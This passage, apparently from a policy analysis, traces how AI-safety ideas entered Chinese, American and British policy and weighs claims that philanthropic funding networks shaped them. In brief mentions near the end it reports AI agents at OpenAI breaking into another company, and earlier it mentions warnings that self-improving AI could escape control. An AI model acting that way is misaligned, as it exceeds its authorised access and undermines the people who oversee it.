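| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | binding | registration and a security assessment before release, mainly for content and individual rights |
| Company commitments (2024 and 2025) | voluntary | testing; misuse "in frontier fields" added in 2025 |
| Basic security requirements, GB/T 45654 (April 2025) | recommended standard, used in assessments before release | 31 risks, mainly to do with content, fairness, rights and reliability |
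| Shanghai framework (July 2025) | voluntary | red and yellow lines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | guidance | weapons and loss of control |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | binding, but its AI article describes what the state will do | better monitoring and assessment of AI risks in general |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first governance framework a "toolbox" rather than hard law. Chinese regulators often try out a policy as guidance first, and that guidance can later become binding. TC260 issued version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026.

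China already has the legal power to keep a model from the public until the state approves it, which Anderljung and colleagues only tentatively suggested in 2023. The CAC uses this power mainly to check whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. Under a February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements, developers were to watch for self-replication and for help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard covers 31 risks but has no tests for these dangers, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding such tests.

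### Foreign and domestic sources

Much of the borrowing is easy to document. China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a government-affiliated institute, wrote in its report on governing AI risks (*人工智能风险治理报告*) that it had drawn widely on foreign policies and industry practice.

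Senior Chinese scientists, who did not owe their positions to Western grants, also helped write the international arguments about AI risk. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. That September, Xue and Yao also joined foreign experts in asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

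Concordia AI's case is less clear. In the framework it wrote with Z.AI, it describes itself as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" that wants to prepare the world for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but the description doesn't name its funders. It has close links to the AI safety community. It held a workshop for the framework with FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, and the framework cites papers from GovAI. Bengio took part in its Shanghai forums in 2024 and 2026, and Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the 2026 forum. The Shanghai framework is therefore poor evidence of adoption by organizations without ties to the AI safety community, though the laboratory that put its name to it belongs to the Chinese state's research system.

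The official documents draw more on domestic policy. China has had a national emergency management system since the early 2000s, and Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that meeting, later warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference.

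Party scholars can also arrive at thresholds from the Party's own concepts. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, cites Chernobyl as a warning and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. He bases these proposals on "bottom-line thinking", a Party term for planning around the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues write that other countries are "independently" reaching conclusions similar to China's. That claim is too strong for the company frameworks and the laws based on them, which share a few sources. The Shanghai framework's yellow line builds on one of those sources, and two of the paper's lead authors had support from GovAI and the British ERA Fellowship. The claim is more plausible for emergency planning, where China had the institutions long before anyone proposed an RSP. However, the joint appeal by Chinese and foreign experts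 came five months before AI appeared in the national plan.

### What China left out, and its suspicion of American motives

Chinese officials adopted the AI safety community's list of dangers more readily than its remedies. No national rule requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, set capability thresholds, publish a frontier safety framework or pause when safeguards fall behind. Unlike the European and American laws, the governance framework doesn't single out models by training computation. None of the twelve company frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 came from a Chinese developer.

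One reason, the Asia Society has argued, is that the state is still concerned first with controlling information. Another is that rules on the most capable models can look like a way for the United States to gain a competitive advantage. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. A country that leads in AI could set a danger threshold just above its own companies' released models, declare foreign models unsafe, or justify limits on chip exports as a precaution.

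The suspicion has some basis. Karnofsky had hoped that RSPs would appeal to people who wanted the United States to stay ahead, and CAISI's tasks include looking for foreign influence in rival countries' systems. But the laws that came out of RSPs in California, New York and Illinois mostly burden American developers, so they seem poorly suited to holding China back.

China usually tries to move discussion of frontier AI risk to the United Nations, where it has more say. At the Chinese-hosted World Internet Conference in November 2025, a specialist committee's programme proposed a UN-centred framework for managing frontier risk (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Two months earlier, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China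 #23*). Some Chinese scholars still expect the two governments to work together directly. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, a centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

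## Money, jobs and personal ties between originators and adopters

People from the AI safety community could reach Chinese officials mainly through publications and conferences. In Washington and London, they could also give grants, lend staff and offer draft texts. Since 2023, journalists, scholars and politicians have argued that the community's ideas spread more because of these resources than because of the quality of the ideas.

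One funder, Open Philanthropy, paid researchers to describe the danger, supported think tanks that officials consult about it and financed fellows who worked for legislators. A senator could hear much the same advice from an expert witness and from their own staff, and mistake it for agreement among independent sources. The argument doesn't require a conspiracy. Nobody would have to reject rival proposals, because few people would be there to make them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress gives a technology only brief attention, and might never return to bias or privacy if it spent that time on distant catastrophes.

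### Fellows in Congress

Venkatasubramanian was speaking to Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), still the best-known account of the network. Much of the article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, as a 1970 law allows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first group of fellows.

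The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees with a large role in AI policy.

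Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so these jobs weren't secret, although Fortune (2023) summarised the report as showing an organisation "covertly wielding influence". The fellows' effect on policy is much less clear. As evidence that they helped write bills, Politico cited an Open Philanthropy web page that included "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. One senator's office replied that its fellow mostly worked on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

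Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursues no particular policy goals, doesn't direct fellows to particular offices and doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in screening or placing fellows. But in August 2022 it had written that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while also promising to value ideological diversity. If the programme attracted applicants who already shared those interests, Open Philanthropy would not have needed to give them instructions.

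Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows shouldn't work on any subject in which their funder has a policy interest. His objection holds even if every fellow thinks independently.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

People at RAND with ties to the network came closer to writing policy text. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the plan wasn't final. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny,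 who had worked with Alstott in the Biden White House.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Executive Order 14110. Senator Ted Cruz made the same charge in a letter on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. Cruz wrote that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. He also wrote that the order contained all six of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, but a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

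This is the strongest evidence that people close to the founding network supplied the wording of an official policy. The July 2023 paper's definition of frontier AI and its figure of 10^26 operations may also have reached the order through RAND's drafts. The drafts could show whether this happened, but they don't seem to be public.

Cruz's letter makes unproven accusations and contains mistakes. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023.

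The order shows some limits to RAND's influence. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and effects on workers as well as dangerous models, so the White House hadn't dropped the rival concerns. It didn't create the licensing system that Alstott had promoted in April, but that proves little, because Biden would probably have needed Congress to create one. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on securing model weights, told VentureBeat that the order's rules on weights had already appeared in the White House commitments of July 2023. He also said his centre hadn't known about the order.

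### Britain's Taskforce

Politico also wrote that researchers from the effective altruism movement who focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated the members of the Frontier AI Taskforce that autumn and published its findings in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

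The clearest example in The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) was Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. In 2017, Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. That year Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. The report cites Open Philanthropy's own grant page, which has a section disclosing such relationships. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran and with which the government was working.

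The other examples are ties to a technology company, and they would support a charge of industry influence better than one of control by effective altruists. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company that raised money from two founders of DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio's research institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. The Citizens concluded that the Taskforce might "sideline public safety", but it didn't identify any decision that these relationships had changed.

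### The grants

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The same gift can therefore appear in two databases, and adding their totals would count it twice. The table counts each such gift once where the dates and amounts make that possible.

| Recipient | Recorded gifts | Part in the spread of the four ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 | helped hold workshops on how to define frontier AI |
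| RAND | about $26.7 million in 2023, at least $20 million in 2024 and 2025 | reported drafts for the executive order; standards for protecting model weights |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | about $13.0 million in ten grants from 2020 to February 2025, $2.8 million in June 2025 | led the July 2023 paper on frontier AI |
| Horizon | about $11.8 million from Good Ventures in tax filings | placed fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
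| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 |

The sums for CSET and the Center for AI Safety come from Politico. GovAI's ten grants are on Open Philanthropy's list, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records the later grant, which was for research and for training people to enter the field. Most of GovAI's money came as general support, so the funder wasn't paying for particular papers. These grants help explain why somebody had time to write the July 2023 paper, but they don't explain why a British minister accepted its definition.

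The gifts to RAND supported work closer to government. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny used the April 2023 money for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund to inform policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that October, the month Biden signed his order. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a graduate school and a centre for China studies among the uses of that money. Tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show two more gifts that year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) records $10 million that September for testing AI.

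METR's funding is more mixed. In October 2024 it announced a grant of about $17 million for a joint project with RAND on testing for dangerous capabilities. The money came through the Audacious Project, a programme at the conference organiser TED that pools money from several donors.

It is hard to judge how much Horizon depends on its first patron. The Good Ventures figure comes from filings compiled by the grants website Granted AI. In 2024 Horizon also received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard's charitable programme, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both organisations manage money for donors whose names needn't appear in the filings. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who completed Horizon's fellowship has stayed in policy or public service.

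*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum analysis, found that government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada and others set up institutes. A critic could argue that governments were by then paying for an agenda that private donors had developed.

### The jobs

Several originators of the four ideas later worked for bodies that adopted them. In April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the new American institute. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented the appointment as part of a broader pattern of influence by effective altruists. Jade Leung, a main contributor to the July 2023 paper, moved from OpenAI to the British institute and became its chief technology officer.

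Both could shape how their institutes tested models. But the Biden administration had announced its institute five months before Christiano's appointment, so his job there can't explain the decision to create it. His earlier seat on the British advisory board is better evidence of influence, because the Taskforce was still deciding what to test.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and was once the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He joined the company in January 2025 and has worked on its responsible scaling policy, which he helped originate. Just over a year later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other companies didn't. His presence evidently didn't prevent this, and he may have agreed with it. When an originator works for an adopter, it is hard to tell which is influencing the other.

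Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and in 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, was one of the company's four directors. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

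The Examiner had obtained documents showing that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became known for helping to restrict chip exports to China. Anthropic later supported that policy, but it is not one of the four ideas. He replied that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper itself pointed out that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

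Some ties formed after the policy decisions they seem to explain. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), from the committee that advised former British ministers on new jobs, concerns a paid post for Rishi Sunak as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Sunak had hosted the Bletchley summit nearly two years earlier, so the appointment is poor evidence that Anthropic's money led him to hold the summit.

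### How the community trains its experts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how the community recruits people and produces knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. A student might join a university club, read the forums, choose a career on the community's advice, and still read and discuss the same research while working at an AI company. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations keep the community's views in the wider debate.

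This explains how similar advice can come from many people without anyone coordinating them, but it doesn't show that officials lacked other advice. The researchers deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, largely outside their study, so it doesn't show whether those communities train and place people in much the same way.

The study also describes events that partly test how much money mattered. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave the community large sums in 2022, then dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November. The ideas entered government policy the following year, after the community had lost one of its largest donors and much of its reputation. Open Philanthropy was still giving, so this doesn't show that money was unimportant, but the ideas' progress clearly didn't track the total available.

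*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, gives donors more weight. It attributes the field's rise in leading companies partly to its close relationship with major funders, and describes the field as elite-led rather than a mass movement. Siméon Campos is the critic of RSPs whose benchmark SaferAI later used, so this account comes partly from inside the community. But the chapter also says that the AI ethics movement has had "unusual success" in getting policy attention, and that government strategies very commonly include long sections on ethics. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the safety community crowded ethics out.

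### The charge in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

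Her tally counts money for studying or reducing the risk, so it includes technical research as well as advocacy. Sacks inferred from it that donors had bought public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to American charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, so any donations meant to make the public fear extinction had failed.

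Critics of the network could be right that it has a lot of money, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about its aims and whom it serves. Sacks considers it a threat to the AI industry. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and concern for the distant future receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology.

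The Stanford Review, a student publication, made the boldest claim in autumn 2026, when it alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face break-in to win support for slowing AI development. A similar memo circulated in the White House around the same time. The Review's evidence consists of the past jobs, forum accounts and donations of people involved in the response, and the timing of events. Two bills appeared in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Five days later, about 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter that two nonprofits had helped organise. In September, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced online that he was resigning from Anthropic.

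The interview shows that Coxon planned his publicity with a newspaper, which doesn't require a network. One of the two bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft its sponsors released in June, before the break-in. The Review notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow down, but both run companies that compete with his, and neither needed an effective altruist to tell him about the incident. The Review cites no message or meeting in which anyone agreed on a plan. It also wrongly names Tallinn as the head of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but Max Tegmark leads.

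The same method would also link the critics to the AI safety community. Peter Thiel co-founded The Stanford Review, which Sacks once edited. Thiel was also the main donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the danger of human extinction from AI. Campos and Schiff report that the institute's founder introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. These ties do not show that the Review was secretly working for the AI safety community.

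### Replies from the network, and money on the other side

People in the network first reply that few others knew the subject. Nevo told VentureBeat that the effective altruism community had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met its members. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. Politico found that supporters and critics agreed that Washington was short of technical staff.

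The shortage of experts can explain why officials hired these people, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of agenda control, because which subjects have experts depends partly on funding. Open Philanthropy had been paying people to specialise in catastrophic risk for years. If another donor had spent as much on studying automated welfare decisions, officials might have found more experts on that.

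The rival agenda also had money and access. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest, including on protecting rights and workers.

The network's defenders also say its methods are ordinary. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science pay for congressional fellows too, and Buchanan noted that the Trump administration had used the same law to hire AI experts. "It is literally what we do," Nevo said of RAND's advice to policymakers. But a common practice can still give donors too much influence. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network with one built by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, meaning it as a criticism of both.

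Opponents of AI regulation have also spent heavily. Leading the Future, the political fund that opposed the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from OpenAI's president, Andreessen Horowitz and others. That is slightly more than CSET received from Open Philanthropy in its first years. Meta has set up separate funds with tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules.

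Most of this election money arrived too late to explain how the four ideas first entered policy in 2023. At that time, leading companies supported testing, and some even asked for licensing. The later spending helps explain why legislators weakened subsequent bills.

### Proposals that failed

If the founding network controlled the agenda, more than its mildest requests should have succeeded. The AI safety community also made three much more demanding requests.

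On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly. Bengio and Musk were among those who signed.

No leading developer announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company that July. Any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals, and no agency had the power to make them all stop or to check whether they had. Many of the best-connected people in the community also didn't support the letter. By that autumn, Karnofsky and ARC Evals were promoting RSPs instead. The letter's failure therefore shows the wider community's weakness more than the founding network's.

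Licensing is a better test, because well-connected people did ask for it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a possible measure in their July 2023 paper. Alstott circulated his plan. Matheny and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, both recommended licensing to a House committee. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked Congress for it. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included it in their proposed framework for AI legislation.

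Congress never adopted licensing, and Trump's 2026 order on testing expressly ruled out making it mandatory. One reason was the fear that licences would protect the leading companies. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones that built less dangerous systems. Many experts disputed Levine's claim, and the network itself was divided over licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

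Congress also failed to pass a general law on discrimination or privacy in AI, so the proposal's defeat partly reflects how rarely Congress legislates on technology. Still, the network's access to Senate offices got its proposal only a hearing.

Proposals for binding halts have also failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of dangerous models, and New York removed a similar ban from its law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Many thousands of people signed, including prominent conservatives, but no government adopted the ban. The employees, in their letter, and Amodei, in his 2026 essay, asked for slower development rather than a complete stop, but Trump rejected that too. OpenAI did pause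 some of its work that summer, on its own terms, after its agents had broken into another company.

Governments have been readiest to accept the requests that burden developers least, such as testing and disclosure. This suggests that the companies' consent mattered more than the network's access, at least in the United States. The strictest rules also clearly didn't follow the largest grants, which supports the same reading. Most of the money in these grant records went to organisations in Washington, yet Congress has placed no binding duties on frontier developers. The European Union has, although the records show far less spending in Brussels. The comparison is imperfect because the EU regulates products more readily than Congress does.
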